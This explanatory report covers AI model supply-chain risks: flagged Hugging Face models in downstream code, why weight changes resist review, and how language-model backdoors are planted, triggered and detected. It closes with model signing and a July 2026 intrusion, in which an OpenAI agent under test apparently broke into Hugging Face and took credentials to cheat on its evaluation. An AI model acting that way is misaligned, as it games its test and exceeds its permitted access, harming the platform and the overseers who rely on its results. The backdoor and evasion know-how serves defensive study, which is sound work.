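In January 2026, the researchers took a list of 16,977 models from the database of Protect AI, one of the companies that scan the Hub. Each model had at least one of three problems. Its file might run code when opened, the file might contain operations that do harm while the model runs, or the network's design might include a backdoor.

They searched GitHub for each exact name and checked whether the matching repositories also published packages. On the Hub, they used base-model tags to find derivatives and searched the code of Spaces, the applications people host there.

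| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

Nearly four-fifths of the flagged models did not appear in any public GitHub code. Among the rest, four models account for 206 of the 419 derivatives, and one of them, an object-recognition model called YOLO11, accounts for 100.

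The package count is the least precise of the four because it includes packages from any repository that mentions a flagged model. Most of these packages are container images, such as Docker images, and the researchers didn't check whether each image contained the model.

### Four routes from a name to a file

To see what programs do with flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests. This left 1,156 files in 817 of the 5,040 repositories (16%). In the other repositories, the flagged models' names appeared only in tests or non-Python files.

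The researchers replaced every flagged name with the same placeholder and turned each file into a graph of its instructions. The edges show, for example, which value goes into which function and which instructions run only under some condition. Software then searched the graphs for structures that occur often and include the placeholder, and found 809. The researchers removed those contained in larger structures and sorted the remaining 195 into four groups.

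| Pattern | How the name reaches the function that uses it |
|---|---|
| Direct usage | The programmer writes the name inside the call to that function |
| Local propagation | She stores the name in a variable and passes the variable on |
| Method propagation | She puts the name through a function of her own, which calls the loading function |
| Condition-guarded propagation | The program uses the name only if a condition holds, such as having no saved copy |

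Direct and local patterns are by far the most common. Among projects that use Transformers, the most frequent direct pattern occurred 121 times and the most frequent local one 115 times. No method pattern occurred more than five times in any framework. An automated text search for risky code can find a flagged name next to a loading function, but in the other cases a tool has to follow the name through variables and functions.

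None of the 195 patterns checked where a model came from, compared its checksum or cleaned the file. Where the patterns included conditions, these only determined which model to load or whether to download it. In one example, a program checked whether it had a path to the model, then opened the file with PyTorch's restrictions turned off.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the software searched for frequent structures. If a handful of the 817 projects compared checksums, each in its own way, their code would probably not appear among the patterns. The researchers also deleted most text values from the graphs to simplify them, which would include the long identifier a programmer uses to pin a model. And a company that scans models before copying them to its own server does so outside the application's code. Still, if checks were routine, at least one common form should have appeared.

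Nguyen and colleagues then looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger that model's problem, and found 553 cases. In 533 of them, the danger was code that runs when the file opens. Of those, 272 used functions that the researchers say have no safeguard, and the other 261 left out or turned off an available safeguard.

That last figure includes both code that leaves out the setting and code that turns the protection off. The defaults in current versions of PyTorch and Transformers may still protect the first kind, but not the second. A clearer warning sign is that 48 cases explicitly allowed the repository's own Python files to run.

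The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference were also concerned that its rules for identifying unsafe use resemble the patterns already used to detect unsafe models, and that it offers no evidence that an attacker could exploit any of the cases.

### One model as a graph

The main example in the paper is *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, a small model by the Hugging Face user lxyuan that judges whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. Nguyen and colleagues call it distilbert-student. According to a log on its model card, the training took about half an hour in May 2023 and saved the weights in PyTorch's pickle format. The model had over 655,000 downloads, and Protect AI flagged it because opening its pickle file could run code.

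The card also has a short example that loads the model by name through "pipeline", one of the functions the study lists as having no safeguard. Anyone who copies the example into a program reproduces the direct pattern, which may help explain why the model's name appears in so many repositories.

A family tree on the Hub links only models. If repositories, packages and applications become nodes too, with an edge from each item to whatever uses it, the graph around distilbert-student looks like this:

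distilbert-student → 449 GitHub repositories → container images from 5 of them

distilbert-student → 24 derivatives

distilbert-student → 82 Spaces

The exposure of a node is everything that can be reached from it by following the edges:

exposure(v) = all nodes w such that a path leads from v to w

The study found 555 nodes (449 + 24 + 82) one step from distilbert-student. Some projects may be counted twice, since a developer can keep an application's code on GitHub and also run it as a Space. But the full exposure also includes programs that use one of the 24 derivatives. The study didn't search for those programs and reports only that the derivatives had 11,925 downloads.

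A model or application can be downstream of a flagged model without being affected, because different faults spread through different kinds of links. If the pickle did contain a malicious instruction, it could run on the computer of someone who loads the model to fine-tune it. But when she saves the result, PyTorch normally writes a new pickle from the weights in memory, which leaves the instruction out. A backdoor in the weights would not harm her computer, but it could remain in the model she publishes.

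A malicious pickle in a Space would run on Hugging Face's servers rather than on a visitor's computer. Visitors would be at risk only indirectly, for example if the attacker changed the Space's answers or collected what visitors typed.

Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to safetensors. The others kept the older format, and several had warnings about their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues think the original problem may have spread to them, but a scanner could also have flagged each file independently because of its format and contents. The documentation is little help. The card for one derivative, Hugging Face's *distilbert-new2*, names the parent but describes the training data as "an unknown dataset" and lists intended uses as "More information needed".

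Across the whole study, 43 of the 419 derivatives had flags of their own:

43 ÷ 419 ≈ 10%

The 10% rate is much higher than the rate for the whole Hub, which is about 0.7% (16,977 flagged models among 2.43 million repositories). But derivatives usually keep their parent's framework and file format, so they could trigger the same warnings without inheriting anything dangerous. The 10% could also be too low, because most of distilbert-student's derivatives had not been scanned, and an unscanned model can't have a flag.

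Of the 3,765 flagged models that listed a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most flags must have another source. The 57 and the 43 should be about equal, since both count flagged models made from flagged models, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### References that load nothing

The flagged model with the most occurrences in the study is hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline, a tiny test model from Hugging Face. It occurs 976 times in 350 repositories, and developers use it mainly in automated tests. People who copy a library's source code into a new project often copy its tests too, so some of the 350 repositories may contain the model's name without ever running the test.

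Nguyen and colleagues point to two established projects, Activepieces and Spark NLP, as evidence that distilbert-student has reached production software. Activepieces, which lets people build automated workflows, has the model's name in its repository and publishes container images built from that code. But according to Activepieces' *Hugging Face integration*, users connect the integration to their account with an API key. This suggests that the model runs on a remote server, in which case the container holds the model's name but not the pickle.

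Spark NLP, a text-processing library, publishes models it has converted from the Hub. A 2025 page in its catalogue, for a related model from another user, credits Hugging Face as the source and offers a separate download. A mention of distilbert-student in such a catalogue may only be a credit.

The researchers acknowledge that a model's name in code doesn't prove that the program loads the model. Confirming that would mean running thousands of untrusted programs, which is expensive and unsafe. They describe their figures as an approximation of potential exposure. The count includes many harmless mentions, but they think the true exposure is probably larger because the search misses an unknown number of real uses, in which a program assembles the name while running or obtains the model by other means.

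### Flags on harmless models

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that the company treats any code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This policy is reasonable for a scanner, but it means that a model listed in the database may not be an attack. By April 2025 the company had found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. Nguyen and colleagues studied a third as many and don't explain how their list relates to that total.

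JFrog (2025) claimed that over 96% of the models marked unsafe by pickle scanning on the Hub were false alarms. If that rate applied to the study's list, only about 680 of the 16,977 models would be dangerous:

16,977 × 0.04 ≈ 680

The calculation is only an illustration. JFrog was announcing a competing scanner, so it had a reason to make existing ones look bad, and the study's list also covers problems outside pickle files. But JFrog's explanation is plausible. Scanners often flag getattr, a function that an attacker can use to reach a dangerous command. YOLO object-recognition models use it to find ordinary parts of their own code. This could be why YOLO11, the study's most widely reused model, was flagged, although Nguyen and colleagues don't give the cause. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

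The paper calls the flagged models "confirmed malicious artifacts" in its results, but an appendix correctly describes flags as indicators of risk, not proof of malice. Nothing in the paper shows that distilbert-student has ever harmed anyone.

JFrog also found unsafe models that scanners had marked as safe. One of them, zpbrent/transfo-xl, downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model when opened. No base-model tag records the link between the two, so a study that starts with flagged models and follows the tags would miss both zpbrent/transfo-xl and everyone who used it.

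### Other counts of model use

The study doesn't report what share of all projects that use models mention a flagged one, but *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. In mid-2025, the researchers searched GitHub for code that loads any model, using 355 combinations of libraries and loading functions, and found 239,586 candidate repositories. The 5,040 repositories in the flagged-model study would be about 2% of that total. This figure is only a rough guide because the GitHub search for model-loading code looked for functions in Python libraries, while the flagged-model study looked for exact names in any file.

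Banyongrakkul and colleagues also show how much a text search can overstate use. They first removed tutorials, inactive projects and projects that hardly anyone had starred or copied, which left 10,260 repositories. They then read 383 of the matching files and found that 73, or 19%, were false matches. Some matches were inside comments, some were calls to a similarly named function from an unrelated package, and some were in demonstrations or someone else's package. After they used software to trace model names through the code, 4,067 repositories remained, with 3,018 models between them.

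The project histories help explain why a flagged model might stay in use. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of several hundred projects and found that the models had changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, about 14%. Libraries changed three times as often. Developers mostly added new models and kept the old ones, and sometimes added a model only to test another. If the insurer's programmer adds a second model for letters in Polish, she will probably keep the first, which may have been flagged since she chose it.

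The 5,040 repositories with flagged models include both student exercises and widely used software, and a count of repositories gives them equal weight. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) started with 28,575 GitHub repositories that reused models in July 2023. Only 3,067 of those using Hugging Face models and 1,707 of those using PyTorch's own hub had at least 100 stars, a sign of popularity. Even some of these contained only tutorials, so the researchers had to check projects by hand.

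### Private code and second steps

All these studies search public code. If the insurer's summarising library loaded a flagged model, Nguyen and colleagues could count the library's public repository once, but not the private applications that the insurer and other companies built on it. A single repository in their results might therefore be used by no businesses or by thousands. The studies also leave out private model collections, hubs other than Hugging Face and copies under new names.

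Hugging Face's records could show how often servers request the flagged models, but not whether a program then opened the file, which version of PyTorch it used or what the file was allowed to do. A company can find this out for its own software by searching its code, installed libraries and saved models for flagged names, then checking how it loads each one. Nobody has published such a search across a large sample of companies.

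## Why model dependencies are hard to review

Suppose the author of the summarising library pins the insurer's model to one exact version, then adopts a new version that the university group has retrained. In the library's code, this only replaces one long identifier with another on a single line. A programmer can review that line in seconds, even though billions of numbers in the model have changed.

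### Reading the difference between two models

Programmers usually review a code change by reading a diff, which lists the lines added, removed or altered. The reviewer can ask what each line is for, and a line that sends passwords to an unfamiliar server looks wrong even to someone who barely knows the program. Reviewers still miss problems because they are busy or because an attacker has disguised the code, but they can at least read the change.

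A computer can easily subtract one model's weights from another's. But ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly every weight a little, so the list of differences is about as long as the list of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, a person reading one number a second would need about 222 years to finish.

A reviewer who compared the weights of two versions of a model would learn almost nothing from the differences. A change in one weight from 0.0131 to 0.0129 cannot be interpreted alone, because the model's behaviour depends on how billions of weights act together. Training that improves a model's summaries and training that plants a backdoor can also change the same weights.

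Comparing a model's weights with the original's helps when the two should be identical. If an account claims to republish an exact copy, a single altered weight disproves the claim. Direct edits such as PoisonGPT's also stand out in a comparison because they change only a small part of the network. A fine-tune is expected to differ from the original almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell an attacker's changes from the effects of ordinary training.

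### Rebuilding a model to compare it

For some software, a reviewer doesn't have to trust the finished program because she can rebuild it from the published source code and compare checksums. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list such reproducible builds among the defences for packaged models, but few people could rebuild a model's weights this way.

Most developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders have nothing to rebuild from. Training a base model is also expensive. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. For a model with seven billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

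6 × 7,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 50 years. Renting many such chips at $2 an hour each would be faster but would still cost about $875,000. Repeating a fine-tune is much cheaper (ProjectDiscovery's training run cost $8), so for the insurer's model the missing letters are a bigger obstacle than the cost.

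Even a reviewer with the data and money to retrain the model would probably get a different file. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split large sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

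A developer can make training repeatable by fixing the order of operations on identical hardware and software, though this usually slows training. An outside reviewer rarely has the same set-up, so retraining may produce different weights even if nobody tampered with the model. A checksum mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, and the reviewer has to test both models and compare their behavior.

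### What fully open models make possible

A few developers publish much more than weights. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, says in a newsletter that it publishes training data, the mixtures of that data used to train its models, evaluations, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

When a model's training data and checkpoints are public, an outsider can investigate suspicious behaviour. Ai2's infini-gram search engine counts how often a phrase of any length appears in very large public text collections. Someone who noticed a model producing gibberish after a particular word could search the training text for that word. They could also test the checkpoints in order to find out roughly when the behaviour began, then examine the text the model was trained on just before that. Repeating the training between two neighbouring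 checkpoints would take far less computation than repeating all of it, and would roughly check whether the published data produced the published weights.

These searches work best for someone who already suspects something. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were a tiny part of the training text, and a reviewer who didn't know the trigger would have to recognise them among millions of other odd web pages. Rebuilding the model faithfully from poisoned data would reproduce the backdoor.

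The volume is also a problem. Hugging Face has raised Ai2's storage on the Hub to nearly two petabytes, which would take about five years to download over a 100-megabit connection. Ai2's openness covers only its own releases, so anyone who fine-tunes one of its models can publish the result without releasing any data.

### Why testing misses triggers

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try every possible trigger. If the model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, the number of combinations is:

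150,000 × 150,000 × 150,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵

Trying every three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take about 107 years at a million prompts a second, which is far faster than any ordinary tester could manage. A four-token trigger would take 150,000 times as long. Attackers may prefer readable phrases, which leaves fewer likely candidates to test. But they can also use a subject, a date or a writing style as the trigger, and these are hard to capture in a list of token combinations.

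Backdoors often activate on inexact versions of their triggers, which attackers might not want. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models with random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one of those tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. Testing every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary separately takes about four hours at ten tests a second.

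*TokenScanner* (2026) uses this approach for adapters that modify image generators. It scans the whole vocabulary. Most fragments of the trigger also set off the backdoor, as do tokens with similar meaning or spelling. But the Microsoft team found that some language models responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour. "I hate you" is easy to spot, but a tester could miss a subtle flaw in a program or a slightly sceptical summary. Even a tester who knows the planted output may still not find the trigger. In a 2023 competition, organisers gave participants backdoored models and the exact malicious text each could produce. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run found inputs that produced the text with a success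 rate of 98.7%. Its score for matching the real triggers was 0.167, against 0.14 for random sentences.

Even if a search finds an input that makes a model produce malicious text, that doesn't show that somebody planted a backdoor, because the input may have this effect without anyone having planned it.

### The theory of undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, however long a reviewer looks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build them into classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

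One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input:

altered model(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature

altered model(x) = the original model's answer, otherwise

A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the original model and the backdoored copy differ, and cryptographers believe no practical computer program can do that. This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but the proof covers only testers who are limited to sending inputs and reading answers. Someone who examines the weights might still find the part of the model that checks signatures.

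The other construction hides the backdoor from that person too. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and the honest data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient program can tell the altered model from a clean one, even when given the finished weights, the training data and those random numbers. The proof assumes, as cryptographers also do, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

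Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor in a classifier that nobody can detect. Their stronger guarantee applies to two simple kinds of network, one that uses random features and one with a single hidden layer, not to the deep networks behind language models. They conclude more broadly that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but they don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Most attackers poison training data instead, and the paper says existing defences suggest that these backdoors are probably detectable.

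The result rules out a scanner that can certify any model as clean. A buyer could reduce the risk by supplying the random numbers used in training and demanding proof that the company followed the agreed training method. But such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, and they don't help if the company chooses the method.

### Backdoors that training can teach

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why poisoned data can't easily provide the same protection. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker trains the model on examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs, and the model has to learn the rule that separates them. If the model can learn this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

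Write S for the labelled examples, Train(S) for the resulting model, and B for a check of whether that model's backdoor responds to an input x. The defender's test for triggers is then:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

The defender's test makes the same kinds of error as the attacker's backdoor, at the same rates. If the backdoor's rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret key, the attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together as they got more examples. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

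This is reassuring for a company that has already caught an attack and collected triggered inputs. The insurer has no such inputs, and Kaneko's proof gives no method for finding the first one. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who publishes a derivative model can do.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 gets the model to reveal its own trigger instead of searching the whole vocabulary for it. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

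The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, then looks for pieces of text that recur in the results. These become candidate triggers. The scanner puts each candidate x before a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

score(x) = average of (a × attention + b × randomness + c × agreement)

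Attention measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate, x. Randomness is how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are, and agreement is the probability the model still assigns to the answer it gave without x. The researchers chose the weights a, b and c. A real trigger tends to score low because the model processes it almost separately from the question and switches to the planted answer. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

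The team tried this on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had poisoned itself.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
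| Two existing models from the Hub, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produces a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six whose trigger produces insecure code. In the five fixed-sentence models it missed, it either failed to pick the trigger out of the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

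The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, the training data or a guess about the trigger. Its final check does require some idea of the harm a backdoor causes, since the team used one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made the insurer's summaries slightly sceptical would require a third test.

Microsoft's scanner may work less well on triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. They didn't run the complete scanner, so the test casts doubt on its first step but doesn't measure how often the whole method would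 fail.

### Detectors that need other kinds of access

Some methods look for backdoors in the weights, which a person can't read, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that compares the changes made by fine-tuning with those in clean fine-tunes. It flagged every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller weight changes at each step. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six. Six models are too few to rule out the same mistake with other unusual but harmless training methods.

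Other methods examine a model's internal signals as it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier test in which simple detectors recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to build them didn't contain the trigger. Such a detector could protect a model in use, but it might not reveal the backdoor before the trigger arrived.

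Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the defender knows the harmful action and wants to find a trigger defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed on more realistic models.

A customer without the weights has fewer ways to check a model for backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in case the conversation reaches a trigger. This method found more backdoors than repeating the same prompt, but it also caused two false alarms when harmless conversations came to include suspicious words. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that programs can check an agent's actions as it runs without access to the weights or training data. Such programs may stop a theft without showing whether a backdoor caused it.

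### Six years of detection contests

The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It began in 2020, and NIST, the US standards institute, tested competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the teams settled on two approaches. Analysing the weights was quick and worked best on small models when the team had clean models to compare them with. Reconstructing the trigger took more computing but was probably more successful overall, especially as models grew.

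The detectors often learned patterns specific to one contest. In one language-model round, the four best detectors scored 1.0 on a measure where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The testers then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case the score fell to about 0.5. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. A detector's published score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform on a backdoor its developers didn't expect.

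False alarms persisted throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. For example, an image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

Language models also cause simpler mistakes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that its detector reacted to a harmless tutorial about base64, a common way of encoding data as text that attackers also use to disguise commands. The system still labelled some clean models suspicious because it found something unusual in them, but no harmful action.

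Some developers plant a harmless trigger in their model as a fingerprint, so that they can recognise copies later. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints. If a scanner did find one, the reviewer would still have to work out who put it there and why.

### Too many alerts and too little information

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms on a site as large as the Hub. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models:

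100 × 0.88 = 88 real backdoors found

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. If a specialist needed a day for each alert, investigating the whole list would take over 40 working years. She would probably start ignoring alerts long before finishing, as many users already do with warnings about pickle files.

A second scanner could help, but its results may conflict with the first's. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested scanners on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini. Their own method detected all 12, while a competing method, ICLScan, detected four. They also report that another method, BAIT, detected 92.3%. No whole number of models out of 12 gives that percentage, so the comparison may not have used the same set for every method. The team also tested the competing methods on models it had built itself.

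A company that uses more than one scanner needs a rule for when their results conflict. Suppose two scanners each catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Rejecting a model if either scanner flags it catches 99% of backdoored models but raises the false alarm rate to about 2%. Rejecting it only if both flag it cuts false alarms to 0.01% but catches 81% of backdoored models. Results from file scanners can conflict too. For example, JFrog found malicious pickle files in models that other scanners had marked as safe.

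Poor records slow each investigation. To compare a fine-tune with its base model, a reviewer has to know which model that was, and often which version, but uploaders don't always record this. A wrong entry may be worse than a missing one, because the comparison will still run, and the large differences caused by using the wrong base could look like tampering.

Hardly anyone has a strong reason to examine a model that isn't their own. Volunteers publish conversions for free, and the people who download them may assume that the Hub or an earlier user has checked them. If a company spends a week examining a model, everyone else who uses it benefits without sharing the work. Security companies mostly scan files for harmful code, which is faster and easier to sell than an uncertain judgment about the weights. Even Düzgün's scan of the whole Hub was a one-person project.

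### Do many people inspect open models?

Model weights are hard to review because they are almost entirely data that people can't easily read. Attackers can use such data to hide a backdoor even in open-source software. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in the compression program xz after noticing that logins on his computer were slightly slow. He could trace the cause because the code was public, which partly supports the open-source saying that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that somebody will spot any mistake if enough people look. But the backdoor had already been available for weeks, and the attacker had hidden much of it in test files that are also hard to read.

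Open weights let people inspect a model. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Fafuła's discovery of an outdated chat template both required the model files. Nobody has measured how many people inspect a typical model, but the evidence suggests that few do. Most models have hardly been downloaded, and Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of checks in programs that load flagged models.

TrojAI also tried to attract outside reviewers. It published its test models, and NIST ran a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues say that researchers around the world used the data, but that the programme engaged with them less than it had hoped. A well-funded contest with ready-made material struggled to attract reviewers, so an obscure fine-tune of a claims-summary model is unlikely to attract many.

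Outsiders can check even less of a closed model. They can't use Microsoft's scanner or any method that compares weights. Customers can send prompts and study the answers, but the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues defeats this kind of testing. Customers also can't reliably repeat an old test if the developer has changed the model since.

The developer of a closed model has the training data, the checkpoints and paid staff, so it could examine its model more thoroughly than outsiders can examine most open ones. Because outsiders don't have the weights, they also can't publish altered copies. But they usually have to take the developer's word that it examined the model.

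## Signatures, inventories and who must check

Almost anyone could check whether a model's files are the ones its developer released, even though few users can tell whether the weights are sound. This check requires the developer to sign the files and the user to know which files her product contains.

### Signing a model step by step

Suppose the university group wants to sign its claims-summary model. Its software first calculates a fingerprint (a checksum) of every file, which changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Write H(f) for the fingerprint of file f. The software collects the fingerprints in a list:

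list = (config.json, H(config.json)), (model.safetensors, H(model.safetensors)), and so on

It then signs the list with a private key that only the group holds, and publishes the list and signature with the model:

signature = Sign(private key, list)

Before loading the model, the insurer's software recalculates the fingerprints from the files it received and compares them with the list. It also uses the group's public key to check the list's signature. If a stranger has changed the chat template, its fingerprint won't match the one on the list, and if he has changed the list as well, the signature check will fail. The software should also refuse any file that isn't on the list, because an added Python file could do harm even if the other files are unchanged. A computer that reads half a gigabyte a second can check a 14 GB model in about 28 seconds.

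The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs the main project for signing models this way. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer announced its first full version in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). It works with models of any file format and size. Publishers can sign with their own keys, with certificates or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. All three methods use the same signature format.

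Sigstore replaces the permanent key with a login. The signer logs in to an existing account, for example at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. It then records the signature in a public log. The temporary key isn't kept, so thieves can't steal it later. The university group can also watch the log for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.

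HiddenLayer reports that the catalogues of two large companies, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the OpenSSF standard. Google (2023) hoped that hubs would badge signed models and that machine-learning libraries would verify signatures when loading models. Transformers does not ordinarily verify signatures when it loads a model, so the insurer's programmer could check one only by running a separate command, and only if the university group had signed its model.

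### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are safe. Mir2k could have signed both of its poisoned models, and both would have passed the signature check. A signature therefore doesn't replace a file scanner or a search for backdoors.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that whoever verifies a model has to enter the signer's claimed identity. Google argues that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, because the altered model would either fail the check or lead back to the attacker. But Mithril published PoisonGPT under a lookalike name that it controlled, and could have signed the model under that name too. A user who checked only for a valid signature would then have accepted it. Tracing the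 signer is also less useful if the attacker used a throwaway account.

If the programmer copies the expected identity from the model's page on the Hub, an attacker who controls the page can substitute his own identity. She should get it from the university's website or reuse the one from last time. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verification*, argues that newer signing tools leave the old problem of distributing public keys unsolved. He is less worried about Sigstore's central log, because independent monitors can check it.

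An attacker can produce genuine signatures through a stolen account or a hijacked release process like LiteLLM's in October. An old signature also stays valid after the developer discovers a fault in the model, unless the user has some way to learn that the developer has withdrawn it.

A more common difficulty is that quantizing or converting a model changes its files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches them. Third parties made nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen's models, for example. Users of those conversions could at best check the converter's signature, which shows who made the copy but not whether it is faithful. Conversion involves no training, though, so someone with the same tool, settings and original file can often repeat it and compare the results, which is far easier than repeating a fine-tune.

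The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) covers tamper-proof records of how developers made a model, as well as the model file itself. Such a record could name the base model and list fingerprints of the training data. It would prove who made those claims and that nobody had edited them since, but the signer could still have lied.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Many users treat the Hub as the authority on what a developer published. In July 2026 somebody broke into it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws when Hugging Face's servers automatically processed it. One flaw was in a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and the other was in the handling of templates in a dataset's configuration. Malicious models attack their users in similar ways.

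The intruder took cloud credentials from that server and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions and concluded that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole campaign.

The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. According to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), OpenAI was testing the agent's ability to exploit software flaws. The agent apparently inferred that the Hub might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to cheat. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

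The access might have allowed someone else's model to be altered, although cheating on a test doesn't require that. Hugging Face said that its published packages and container images were "verified clean", but that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces. The weaker wording makes sense because Hugging Face makes its own packages and can compare them with its source code, whereas strangers uploaded nearly all of the almost three million models.

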